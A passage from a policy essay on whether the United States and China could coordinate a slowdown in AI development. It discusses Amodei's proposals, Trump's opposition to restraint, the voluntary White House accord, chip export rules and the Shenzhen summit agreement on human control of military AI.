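Amodei proposes slowing China's AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures, which include restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them, better protection against theft, and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. If these measures slowed China by six weeks, American companies could spend six weeks on safety and keep their lead.

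This plan makes it easier for the United States to slow down first, but it may make it harder to persuade China to follow. If Beijing thinks a slowdown is meant to keep China behind, joining would mean accepting second place. The Chinese government would also have to believe that American companies were using the time for safety and not secretly working on stronger models.

### The American government's position

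The main American objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Anthropic shares much of this view, although it is asking for a slower pace. In a policy paper on what the race might look like in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

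Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China. He also points out that Amodei's objection seems to be to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and does not apply to one that includes every relevant country. Amodei also objects that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether these two objections would be enough for him to reject a pause that China joined.

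President Trump objects to almost any restraint on AI. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". That month he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told other leaders at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his preferred name for AI). In the same speech he said that the technology had some bad elements, which people had to manage very carefully.

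His government has instead asked the companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. All six took on the same commitments on the same day, so none had to commit before the others. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that thinks its competitors are cheating has little reason to keep to it.

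A law would be more reliable. Amodei proposes independent tests and a regulator that could block the training or use of a dangerous model. Some members of Congress want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently. The Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which improves the chances of an AI law, but Punto Informatico notes that Trump can veto it.

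The American government has a mixed record on restricting chips, which affect its lead most, so fear of losing that lead does not seem to fully explain its policy. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the government announced a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Trump reportedly put off tougher limits, saying he did not want to insult China just before visiting it, and suggested the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years.

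Alexander had noticed the same inconsistency a year earlier, singling out David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who opposed safety rules but worked to loosen export controls. Commercial interests and diplomacy, as well as fear of China, evidently shape the policy, so the government's statements about the race don't reliably show how it weighs the possible outcomes.

### China's position and the dialogue with the United States

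Chinese leaders talk about cooperation more than the American government does. In July, President Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has called for countries to share open-source AI. These appeals serve China's interests, since a country that is behind in AI gains from sharing and from any rule that slows the country ahead.

Since 2023, China has also required its own companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public an AI system that could influence public opinion. Much of the purpose is to control the systems' output, and the rules do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public. The rules show that Beijing is willing to impose costs on its AI industry, but not that it would slow frontier research.

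Alexander describes China's strategy as fast following. In his account, China expects to need ten years to catch up in making chips, accepts that its models will be a year or two behind until then, and aims to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. If this is right, a short American pause would help China less than American opponents of a pause assume, because China is not trying to overtake the United States in the most advanced models. China would also have little to pause, so it would lose little by agreeing to a limit on those models.

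The US and Chinese governments began to formalise their contacts in September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, though Washington wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

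Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. According to Bessent, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

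None of these steps requires either country to develop AI more slowly. The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and shared tests could make both countries' systems safer without making them much more capable. If AI came to fight faster than people can follow, a state that kept the promise about military decisions would be at a disadvantage against one that did not. Neither country has said how the other could check that it is keeping the promise.

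### From rival companies to rival states

American AI companies are better placed than states to match each other's restraint. One government can punish any of them that breaks a promise, if it chooses to. Employees who move between them bring news of what rivals are doing. A company that falls behind may lose customers or its independence, but it doesn't fear invasion. Even so, the clearest case of matching so far is OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, and Mowshowitz doubts that either company has fully carried it out. That is discouraging for states, which have more at stake and no authority above them.

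States are better placed than companies in other respects. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies on the pace of development are legally difficult and need government support, because competition law restricts what companies can arrange. Agreements between governments don't face that restriction. Governments also have satellites, spies and trade sanctions, and no shareholders who expect higher revenue every quarter.

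Several companies can also show restraint at the same time because they face the same pressures, not because they are matching each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, when AI systems had caused a series of incidents and politicians were threatening to regulate the industry. Each might have done so even if the other had not existed. Evidence of matching would be a company that had no incident of its own but delayed its training because a rival had delayed its own.

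For states, the comparable evidence would be a Chinese developer delaying a model because an American developer had done so, or a government forcing it to. Anthropic's six-week delay could in principle prompt such a response, but it is short compared with the gap between American and Chinese models, so Chinese companies may not need to change their plans. If the Chinese government did nothing, it might be ignoring the delay, exploiting it or waiting to see whether it was genuine, and the US government would be unable to tell which for the first few months.
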